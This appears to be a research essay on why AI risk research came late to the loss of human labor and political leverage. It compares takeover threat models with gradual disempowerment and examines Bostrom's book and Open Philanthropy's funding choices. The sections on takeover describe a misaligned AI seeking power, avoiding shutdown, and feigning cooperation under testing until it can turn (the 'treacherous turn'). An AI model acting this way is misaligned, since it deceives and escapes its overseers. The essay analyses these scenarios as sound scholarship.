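# Why AI risk research came late to the loss of human economic and political leverage

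## The two threat models and three explanations for their late arrival

AI risk research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and what might prevent it. The main concern is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Researchers organize the work around threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about and who or what would cause it.

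In the field's best-known threat model, a misaligned AI takes power away from people. In the other, people could lose their leverage even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. If machines do nearly all work, states and firms stop needing ordinary people's labor, taxes and military service, so people can no longer pressure them by threatening to withhold these things. Institutions may then stop serving most of the population. Writers published versions of this argument years before 2024, but alignment researchers built little on them until 2025.

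### Takeover

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the conventional picture to two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In the stock illustration, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system's only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off, or to use their bodies as raw material. In single-agent takeover, one misaligned AI quickly becomes able to control the world and does so.

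Takeover does not have to involve a single system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument six premises, with 2070 as the horizon:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
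3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises were true at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. He gave less weight than some earlier writers to one actor dominating the world, and his fifth premise allows for the combined power-seeking of many systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument for philosophers, along with the premises that critics attack.

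Every version of the power-seeking AI threat model involves an adversary. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. The slower threat models are more like contamination, because in them people can be disempowered without anyone trying to disempower them.

### Labor leverage and gradual disempowerment

Labor leverage is the power people have over states and firms because those institutions need their work, taxes and military service. In the labor-leverage threat model, AI removes that need and therefore the power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) stated the core of this model in *The Turing Trap*, an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, where he argued that workers lose "economic and political bargaining power" as machines become better substitutes for them. The output of a fully automated economy could in principle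 be shared widely, but people who lived on their share would be badly placed to stop anyone from taking it away.

In Brynjolfsson's account, most of the know-how an economy depends on has been in people's heads, where nobody else can own it. Controlling an indispensable asset gives people a say in decisions as well as an income. Once the know-how moves into machines, it can be bought and concentrated like any other property.

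*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), published three years later, gives the fullest statement of the model. It argues that powerful organizations have two reasons to look after ordinary people. People produce a return, usually as taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credibly threatening a regime. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings benefits from building schools and keeping courts honest. Labor-replacing AI removes that return, and Drago and Laine expect the spending to disappear too.

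Gradual disempowerment is a wider idea that includes the loss of labor leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term for a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power. When AI systems produce much of what people read, watch and believe, human tastes and needs have less influence on which ideas spread. As people lose economic power, they also lose political power, and the laws written under those conditions weaken their economic position further. Both threat models include the step from economic to political loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, also describes how people who lose economic leverage lose political and social influence.

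The two threat models differ most over who loses. In the labor-leverage model, the people who own the AI systems and the officials who tax them gain. Under gradual disempowerment, they could in principle lose too, if competition pushes them to hand over one decision after another until they no longer control anything. A reader can find the first model convincing and the second far-fetched, so it matters which one a given researcher was rejecting.

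Kasirzadeh's own alternative to sudden catastrophe, the "accumulative" hypothesis, resembles gradual disempowerment, but the two should be kept separate. In her hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. Gradual disempowerment needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, and it could happen while output grew every year.

Official bodies have not settled how to classify these dangers. The loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers only "active" scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine control. A footnote refers readers to a section on human autonomy for "passive" scenarios, in which people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important social functions. The chapter on labor markets deals with jobs, wages and inequality. The loss of labor leverage fits none of these sections well, because people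 lose that leverage when others stop relying on their work, whether or not anyone relies too much on AI. A few months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed a gradual growth in AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence among the routes to loss of control.

### An invented strike

A toy example shows how the labor-leverage mechanism works. All the numbers in it are invented.

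Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on work. Its workers threaten a year-long general strike unless the rulers provide schools, which cost 20 units, and health care, which costs 15, and extend the right to vote to more people, which the rulers expect to cost them 10. If the rulers care only about revenue, they will make any concessions that cost less than the strike. The three demands cost 45 units in total and the strike would cost 60 in lost taxes, so the rulers grant all three.

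Now machines take over most of the work. Revenue is still 100, but 95 units come from sources that a strike cannot affect, chiefly taxes on automated firms. A strike threatens only 5 units, so the rulers have no reason to grant even the cheapest item on the list.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from work | 60 | 5 |
| Revenue from other sources | 40 | 95 |
| Largest concession worth making if the strike is certain | 60 | 5 |
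| Largest concession worth making if the strike has an even chance of happening | 30 | 2.5 |

In general, the ceiling on concessions is *pL*, where *L* is the revenue that a strike would destroy and *p* is the chance that it goes ahead. Automation lowers the ceiling by a factor of twelve, whatever *p* is, and making the state richer does not raise it. If automation doubled total revenue to 200 and left 5 units from work, the rulers could pay for the list far more easily than before but would have no more reason to do so.

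The starting figure is roughly realistic. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that advanced economies draw their revenue mainly from labor income and secondarily from taxes on consumption. Drago and Laine put corporate taxes at only 11.5 percent of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. The figure of 5 is disputed. Korinek and Lockwood consider what would follow if machines could do virtually all economically valuable work. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects that premise and advises governments not to redesign taxes around a fall in labor income. If Long is right, the scenario in the table's second column will not occur.

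Korinek and Lockwood also find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labor. That might replace the lost revenue without restoring anyone's leverage, because where people live on payments from the state, a tax on their spending only gives the state back some of its own money.

The example understates what workers could threaten before automation because it counts only taxes on work. A real general strike would also stop the firms and ports that supply the other 40 units. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He thinks people's leverage lies in their ability "to not be around to do the work".

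It also leaves out votes and revolts. Suppose that these threaten the rulers with a further loss of 20 units. The ceiling then falls from 80 to 25 instead of from 60 to 5, and the schools survive. Whether this threat would last is one of the central questions in the argument. Drago and Laine think it would not, because they expect machines to replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Someone who expects elections to keep binding governments that no longer need their voters will be much less worried.

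Finally, real rulers want things besides revenue. Drago and Laine rely on an analogy with the resource curse, the claimed tendency of states living on oil or mineral income to neglect their citizens and stay undemocratic, but their evidence is mixed. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened each ruling elite felt. So when workers lose leverage, rulers lose one reason to be generous, and the outcome depends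 on what other reasons they have.

### What counts as neglect

Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups consider worth pursuing but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. One case in *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) is a fight over industrial chlorine chemicals around the Great Lakes. Regulators and industry tested compounds one at a time and restricted those that proved harmful. Environmental groups wanted the whole class treated as suspect, and wanted research into alternatives that the industry had had little reason to develop. The groups saw the gap as a known unknown that deserved study, whereas established researchers may regard such a gap as "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge that is dangerous or not worth having. The concept fits AI risk only loosely, since no organized movement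 was demanding research on labor leverage. It is still useful because it treats missing research as something with causes to look for.

"Neglect" needs a measure, or any idea with fewer papers than its admirers would like will qualify. Four levels of attention serve here:

- An idea is *stated* when someone has set it out in print where people in the field could have read it.
- It is *discussed* when others in the field answer it, whether they agree or not.
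- It is *researched* when people make it the subject of sustained work, with models, data or arguments that build on one another.
- It is *funded* when a grantmaker or employer deliberately pays for that work.

The levels need not come in this order, since a funder can pay for a program before any research exists. An idea can also be at different levels in different disciplines. Brynjolfsson, an economist, had stated the labor-leverage argument in an essay by 2022, but that isn't evidence of whether alignment researchers were discussing it. The paragraph in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts as discussion rather than research, because it only calls for a better understanding of gradual disempowerment. In this history, an idea counts as neglected if it has been available to the field for years without reaching the third or fourth level.

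### Three explanations and what they predict

Explaining why people ignored an idea does not show that the idea is true. Whether they had good reasons for ignoring it is a separate question from whether it is correct.

According to the takeover-framing explanation, researchers pictured the danger as one AI seizing control. On that view, an economy full of obedient machines looks safe by definition, and what happens to its workers is a matter for economists. Frickel and colleagues cite the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's observation that theoretical commitments can lead scientists to see a gap and judge it not worth studying. Kasirzadeh suggests something similar about AI in a footnote: the debate over sudden catastrophe grew up around reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and around models of a single agent acting on its environment, while research on AI's social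 harms ranged more widely.

If framing caused the delay, the field's founding texts should define the problem in a way that excludes obedient AI. When people raised the slower danger, readers should have asked where the power-seeking AI was or recast the argument as a special case of misalignment. Interest should have jumped once somebody named the idea and made it part of the field's vocabulary, even without new evidence. The effect should appear in everyone who learned the subject from the same books, regardless of who employed them. Evidence that prominent alignment researchers described slow scenarios early on, to an attentive audience, would count against this explanation.

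A funder prior is a grantmaker's assumption about which risks matter, held before it judges particular proposals. Frickel and colleagues argue that research tends to rest on elite assumptions because elites set the agenda for both public and private funding. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ and some projects need no outside money. If funders steered the field away from labor leverage, arguments about it should have survived among people who didn't depend on those funders, such as economists at universities or people writing essays in their spare time. Funders' published priorities should also have singled out misaligned AI before any proposals came in, and research on leverage should have grown after funding for it did. This explanation would be weaker if a funder had invited work on the loss of leverage and received few proposals, or if a substantial literature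 had appeared before the grants.

The remaining explanation is that researchers considered the slower danger and sincerely thought it less likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, makes such a judgment. It guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite technically successful alignment are "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It considers it much more plausible that most people lose power to a few, which is close to the labor-leverage model. Because the notes respond to the 2025 paper, they are not evidence of what anyone thought before it.

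If such judgments explain the earlier record, that record should include people who knew the argument and wrote down why they doubted it, preferably with numbers. Surveys should also show researchers rating slow loss of influence well below takeover, and the ratings should not depend much on who employed them. A lack of written doubts would be poor evidence for this explanation. A survey in which researchers rated the two dangers about equally, while nearly all of them worked on takeover, would count against it, though not conclusively, because priority depends on more than probability. The same notes contain an argument for putting off work on the gradual danger, which leaves time to understand it as it unfolds and to use better AI against it, whereas a takeover may leave no time. A researcher who thought the two equally likely could have chosen to work on takeover for that reason.

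These explanations can be hard to distinguish. A funder's assumption may be an honest estimate, and a narrow picture of risk may have made that estimate low. Carlsmith, for example, wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI risk research, and said that the version of the worry he was examining was "not the only version". His percentages apply to the version he examined. His choice of subject is consistent with both takeover framing and a funder's prior. It would support the lower-probability explanation only if he had also estimated the probability of the slower danger. In such cases, the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time help distinguish the explanations.

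Three other explanations are possible, and the first is that sufficiently capable AI seemed far off. Brynjolfsson reported in 2022 that his work with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had covered 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A reader of that result could reasonably have put off studying the end of human work. But takeover also requires very capable machines, and Carlsmith still studied it, looking ahead to 2070. Long timelines therefore better explain why few people worked on AI risk at all than why those few chose takeover. If long timelines were the main cause, interest in takeover and in the loss of human leverage should have risen together as AI improved.

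Low tractability is another possible explanation. Frickel and colleagues describe some undone science as "undoable", as when critics of the chlorine industry argued that no regulator could ever test so many compounds and their interactions one by one. Researchers likewise cannot run a laboratory trial of a state that no longer needs its citizens. If this explanation is right, the record should include remarks from researchers who accept that the danger is real but say they cannot see what to do about it.

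The third explanation is that the field lacked the right expertise. Economists, political scientists and historians study whether rulers keep serving people they do not need, while alignment research drew largely on computer science and philosophy. If missing expertise was the obstacle, the best early statements of the problem should come from outside the field and have few readers inside it, and research should begin when people with the right training arrive. Brynjolfsson, an economist writing for a general academic journal, fits the first half of that prediction, but one case is weak evidence.

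## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the single-agent scenario, 2014

If researchers neglected the loss of labor leverage because they framed AI risk as takeover, the field's founding texts should define the danger in a way that leaves out AI that obeys people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the closest thing to a founding text, only partly fits this prediction. It popularized the idea of a single machine outgrowing human control, but one of its fifteen chapters describes an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, no single agent rules, and people live on their capital or starve.

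### How one machine takes over

Bostrom's argument starts with speed. He expresses the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human programmers supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in ability adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls.

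Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on alignment, defended Bostrom's view that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. In Bostrom's terms, that means a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years.

A fast takeoff turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If going from human level to superintelligence takes a week, the leader finishes before the rival starts, but if it takes twenty years, the two progress almost together. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A machine with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency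 at the top. It would not need an army at the outset, because it could acquire one through hacking, persuasion, planning and invention.

The rest of the argument concerns such a machine's goals. For this part, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, lists the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which together suggest that the machine's goals would bring it into conflict with people. Bostrom adds that testing may not expose the problem, because a weak machine with bad goals has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. He calls this change the treacherous turn.

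The single-agent scenario depends largely on takeoff speed. If ability grows slowly, several projects may reach superintelligence at about the same time without any gaining a decisive advantage. Bostrom discusses that case in chapter 11.

### An economy without human workers

Bostrom uses the term "multipolar scenario" for a future in which no single agent takes over, and gives it about a tenth of the book. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a post for an online reading group, sets out his starting assumptions: cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and the law strongly protects property.

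Because software is cheap to copy, wages fall toward the cost of running a machine. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* restates this with a standard production function, in which the wage is proportional to *A* × *K*ᵇ × *L*ᵃ⁻¹. Here *A* is technology, *K* is capital, *L* is the supply of labor, and *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The exponent on labor is negative, so more labor means lower wages. If *a* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, and machines multiply the supply of labor by ten while nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 percent. Growth in capital and technology raises wages, so wages collapse only if the growth in machine labor outweighs both.

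Bostrom compares workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, and then cars and tractors replaced them. In an excerpt on the blog Afflictor, he writes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after owners had sold many of them to meatpackers. For human workers, the equivalent would be "starvation and death". Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human athlete, artist or leader. The investor Ian Hogarth adds in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* that the horse population later recovered to 10 million as people grew richer and took up riding for leisure.

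Unlike horses, people own capital. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary, quotes Bostrom's prediction that total human income would grow astronomically even without wages, "if humans remain the owners of this capital". People who started with nothing could live well on a small share of other people's wealth, through charity or taxation.

He also describes a much poorer outcome. Digital minds can reproduce almost instantly, so if every new mind draws on a common pool, their numbers grow until each share is tiny. In a passage that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 18*, most humans become "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings".

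The chapter discusses the displacement of workers but doesn't make the leverage argument. Bostrom assumes that property is secure and treats taxing the rich as an option. Under the labor-leverage model, it is unclear why rulers would protect that property or collect that tax once the beneficiaries have nothing to withhold.

A decade later, Beren questioned the assumption about property in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), using a historical comparison. Landowning aristocrats held nearly all the capital in most societies before the Industrial Revolution, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant. The comparison is loose, since other humans displaced the aristocrats, but it shows that a class can own most of an economy and still lose its position when others become more productive.

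Bostrom spends about the last third of the chapter on whether a multipolar world would stay multipolar. A second technological leap might give one of the competing superintelligences a decisive advantage. The powers might also unite by treaty and guarantee everyone a standard of living, although the treaty would be hard to enforce.

### Earlier and later versions of the slow danger

Bostrom had already written about slow catastrophes in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted possible disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. "Crunches" stop humanity from ever reaching a posthuman stage, and "shrieks" are posthuman futures that realize only a narrow part of what is desirable. "Whimpers" are posthuman civilizations that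 gradually and irrevocably lose the things people value.

Among the gradual catastrophes Bostrom calls whimpers, he worried most about one driven by competition. Minds that can copy themselves evolve quickly, and those that spend resources on unproductive pleasures, which he calls hobbyists, grow more slowly than those that spend everything on growth. If the law protects property almost perfectly, hobbyists keep what they own, but their share of the total shrinks. Without that protection, they may die out.

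Suppose, for illustration, that hobbyists start with half of all resources and grow by 2 percent a year while their rivals grow by 3 percent. After a century they hold about 27 percent, and after five centuries less than 1 percent, though by then they are about 20,000 times richer than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2025 between relative and absolute disempowerment. But in Bostrom's version nobody bargains with a ruler, and the hobbyists' share shrinks because they grow more slowly than their rivals, whether or not anyone needs their work.

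Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known alignment researchers, came closer to the leverage argument in an early blog post, *Machine intelligence and capital*. He asks why a person who owns 1 percent of the world's capital today cannot keep 1 percent of the world's resources indefinitely. He attributes this mostly to other people. Workers receive most of the world's income, governments tax the owner's share, and heirs and managers have values of their own.

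Machines could remove all these obstacles. An owner of 1 percent of the machines would also collect 1 percent of what used to be wages, and could build managers with exactly the owner's values. Even redistribution might weaken if machines that shared their owners' values won political representation. Christiano concluded that the arrival of machine intelligence might fix the distribution of influence for a very long time, perhaps with much of it held by machines with alien values. He called this a possible whimper and said it deserved more attention. In the post, he describes human labor as something that keeps the distribution of power from becoming permanent, but not as something workers can threaten to withhold.

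The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a multipolar future in detail. Hanson assumes that the first cheap human-level AIs are "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, which compete for work until their wages barely cover the cost of their hardware. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that all humans would soon have to retire but would be rich collectively, and advised people to get assets or insurance in advance.

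Of these writers, Hanson explained most fully why anyone would leave economically useless people alone. In his abstract for the chapter on humans, he compares them to today's pensioners. Workers do not kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that workers also use, and partly because they have social ties to the pensioners. On episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi made a similar argument about how humans could be protected without leverage. He proposed giving AIs property rights, so that they would come to depend on a system that robbing humans would undermine.

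The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of taking everything from humans, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. The 40 percent figure requires about a hundred generations per human year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a human year allows about 33 generations of thirty years, and the annual risk falls to 15 percent, which is still high. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees.

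Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, develops an idea from his review of Hanson's book but leaves out the human-like workers. In its example, a battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. An automated fund then buys the shares. Each step makes financial sense. If the same thing happens everywhere, companies sell mainly to one another, and the economy keeps growing while people become irrelevant to it.

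Alexander doubted that such an economy could cut itself off from people entirely except by accident, because the first companies must sell to humans and humans remain the ultimate shareholders. He worried more that companies existing only as software on international networks could evade regulation by any government. His essay is the closest of these early texts to gradual disempowerment, but it lacks the labor-leverage argument. He describes governments losing control of companies, whereas in the leverage model governments may keep that control but lose their reasons to use it for ordinary people's benefit.

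### What readers took from the book

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two scenarios, deliberate misuse and abrupt harmful action by misaligned systems, had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. They were introducing a different scenario, so they had some reason to stress how little work others had done on it. But the research group AI Impacts gave a similar picture in *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, which Grace last edited in July 2024. It describes malign AI agents as probably the most discussed extinction scenario and gives destructive competition only two sentences.

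Hogarth shows the same preference in his notes. He mentions the horses but singles out the material on value loading, the problem of giving a machine the right goals, for its mathematical and philosophical interest. One reader's notes are weak evidence about a field, though Hogarth went on to chair the British government's AI taskforce in 2023.

Grace's reading group, which followed a guide from MIRI, scheduled three weekly sessions on Bostrom's multipolar chapter in January 2015. She warned members that the small space he gave to multipolar outcomes probably did not reflect a consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She also suggested research projects, including one on policies for near-total unemployment. In the comments, members argued about population growth, whether copied minds should vote, and whether art is a way of showing off wealth. One feared that the wealthy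 would take most of the resources and leave everyone else to a grim end. By early 2015, writers had stated the displacement argument and people in the field had discussed it, but the leverage argument was still missing.

This rules out the simplest version of the framing explanation, in which researchers never encountered a slow scenario because their founding text didn't include one. Framing could still have influenced which chapters they built on. In his essay, for example, Alexander argued that an automated economy would turn the political problem of regulating corporations into the technical problem of making AI friendly. The framing explanation predicts that people who encounter the slower danger will recast it as misalignment, as Alexander did.

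The same essay also supports the lower-probability explanation, although neither Alexander nor Grace estimated a probability. Alexander thought the future would probably not go this way, because superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" before an economy could form around it. Grace doubted part of the slow danger because she thought humans with some investments would do well unless they lost their property or the human population grew enormously. She wrote that these risks "don't seem so large to me".

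The definition of catastrophe was a subtler kind of framing. Bostrom's 2002 definition counts only extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the first wave of existential risk studies to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Compared with a posthuman future, a prosperous state that ignores most of its citizens may not look like a catastrophe. The definition does cover some political dangers, including a permanent repressive world government and a small group choosing the first superintelligence's goals, which Bostrom places in a category he calls "shrieks".

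Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias". He argued that because people learn about the future largely from fiction, they may overestimate dramatic dangers and dismiss boring ones. For example, a robot takeover makes a better film than a slow fall in bargaining power. Such a bias would be a reason to distrust the field's intuitions, but he offered no evidence that it had shaped anyone's research.

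### The case for starting with takeover

Researchers may have chosen takeover because it was the better problem to work on first. If takeoff is fast, a misaligned machine seizes power before a fully automated economy develops, and people have no chance to correct the mistake. Takeover also raises questions that mathematicians and computer scientists can start on, such as how to specify a goal. As Grace noted in her summary, predicting a multipolar world also requires knowledge of the interactions among many agents.

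Bostrom's 2002 paper gives another argument for this order of work. Hobbyists could survive if their more ruthless competitors were taxed, but any society that refused to impose the tax would outgrow those that did. He therefore thought that a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might be the only way to prevent this. On that view, a researcher who made the first superintelligence friendly would also solve the slow problem.

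The urgency argument depends on takeoff speed, which people in the field were disputing well before 2014. Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected rapid self-improvement, and Hanson doubted it. MIRI itself republished the exchange as a book of more than 700 pages. Researchers who concentrated on takeover therefore had an explicit argument for doing so and easy access to the opposing case. An unexamined picture of the future is thus a less convincing explanation for their focus, though people who joined the field later may have accepted the conclusion without studying the debate.

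The argument that takeover was better defined is stronger, but Hanson's book is partial evidence against it. He applied ordinary economics to a multipolar future in great detail, so the subject could be studied. But he assumed one particular technology and an era that might last only a year or two, so researchers who expected a different kind of AI could not simply apply his results.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that near-term choices might determine whether a whimper happened, even though it would unfold slowly, because a competitive process could be difficult or impossible to stop once it was under way. A friendly singleton would stop such a process, but people would have no leverage over the singleton either, so their welfare would depend on its builders having chosen the right goals.

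## Open Philanthropy's choice of AI risks to fund, 2016

Bostrom had described more than one danger, but there was very little money to study any of them. In 2015, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each ran on about $1 million. Then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI a major priority for 2016. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

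Open Philanthropy was a large enough donor that it could have steered the field away from studying labor leverage. If it did, its published priorities should have singled out misaligned AI before any proposals arrived. This is fairly easy to check because Open Philanthropy explained its choices in unusual detail. In 2016 it ranked automation below both misaligned AI and the misuse of AI by people, but most of its stated reasons had little to do with how likely each danger was.

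### The 2015 investigation

Staff first set out their views in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 "shallow investigation" to help them decide whether the subject deserved more research. They discussed two dangers at some length. One was a powerful agent with the wrong goals, as described by Bostrom, whose book they recommended, and the other was the use of AI for war, surveillance or social control. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, suggested that AI's effects on military strategy might be among the most serious and least studied risks. Staff mentioned unemployment only briefly, near the end, listing "technological disemployment" among the concerns they had "not examined closely".

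Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had seen economic questions about AI before it set its 2016 priorities. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, had invited research proposals, and Open Philanthropy reproduced its list of topics. Under economics, the list included labor market forecasting and the question "How can a low-employment society flourish?", which is close to the question of labor leverage. The institute received more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total, but these covered every topic from software verification to ethics, so the figures do not show whether economists applied.

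Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, came closer to the idea of gradual disempowerment. He warned that people might become unable to understand or intervene in complex automated systems. If such systems ran a government or an economy, he thought, the result could be "a loss of sovereignty". Staff listed this remark among the reasons for taking Bostrom's misaligned agent seriously. The takeover-framing explanation predicts this kind of recasting. But the placement was reasonable, because Steinhardt was worried about machines too opaque for people to control, and that worry is closer to misalignment than the labor-leverage argument is.

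### Why automation came third

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained the new priority in a series of posts. One of them, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition listed several alternative conditions, one of which was AI that could do the tasks accounting for most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total wages, for about what human workers cost. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, so the future he was planning for included the end of most paid work.

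Karnofsky made the main case for funding in a second post that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. It applied the three criteria Open Philanthropy used for every cause. Importance means how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness means how little attention others give it, and tractability means how much useful work a funder could pay for now.

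Karnofsky sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks". Accidents included what alignment researchers call misalignment. His rough impression was that the risk of a catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", given the precautions he expected people to take, but that the stakes could make it very important anyway.

Karnofsky listed automation under "other risks". He thought it might greatly increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs, though he also thought the effects could be highly positive. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely to focus on this type of risk" because he expected the harm to develop gradually, "with opportunities to respond as it develops", and to be less severe and less likely to become a global catastrophe. He also considered it "somewhat less neglected" than misuse and accidents. He added that the ranking could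 "easily change" as staff learned more.

These are sensible reasons for putting unemployment third, but they apply less well to the loss of leverage, which Karnofsky did not discuss. In the labor-leverage model, people gradually lose their ability to respond, so a slow decline helps only if they act early. Workers who foresee the problem can strike while firms still need them, but by the time the harm is obvious, a strike may have no effect.

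The second reason, that the damage would be less extreme, is also weaker for lost leverage. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, but people who permanently lose their influence over the government cannot count on compensation. Karnofsky took permanent political harm seriously, but he discussed it under misuse, where he imagined authoritarians and terrorists acquiring powerful technology. The economic part of the leverage argument therefore fell under "other risks" and the political part under misuse, and neither category covered how losing economic leverage could lead to losing political leverage.

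His remark that automation was less likely to become a global catastrophe gives some support to the lower-probability explanation. But he gave no figure, and he was referring to inequality and poor job prospects.

### Equal odds and unequal funding

A funder can think two risks equally likely and still give nearly all its money to one of them. A rough formula for the value of a grant shows how:

value = *p* × *D* × *T* × (*G* ÷ *F*)

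Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *D* is the damage it would do, *G* is the size of the grant and *F* is what others already spend on the problem. *T* measures tractability, so if *T* is 0.1, a 1 percent rise in spending removes 0.1 percent of the risk. Importance corresponds to *p* × *D*, and neglectedness to 1 ÷ *F*. Karnofsky published no such formula, and all the inputs below are invented.

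Suppose an AI takeover and the loss of human leverage each have a 5 percent chance of happening and would each do 100 units of damage. Suppose also that a funder has $1 million to give.

| Risk | Existing spending | *T* | Share of the risk that the grant removes | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | $10 million | 0.1 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Lost leverage, if crowded | $100 million | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
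| Lost leverage, if crowded and hard to work on | $100 million | 0.02 | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Lost leverage, if hard to work on but not crowded | $2 million | 0.02 | 1% | 0.05 |

In the third row, a grant for work on lost leverage does a fiftieth as much good as a grant for work on takeover. A higher probability of lost leverage could not make up the difference, because it would have to be 250 percent. If returns diminish in proportion to existing spending, the funder should keep giving to takeover research until spending there reaches $500 million. Anyone who inferred the funder's beliefs from its budget would wrongly conclude that it thought lost leverage very unlikely.

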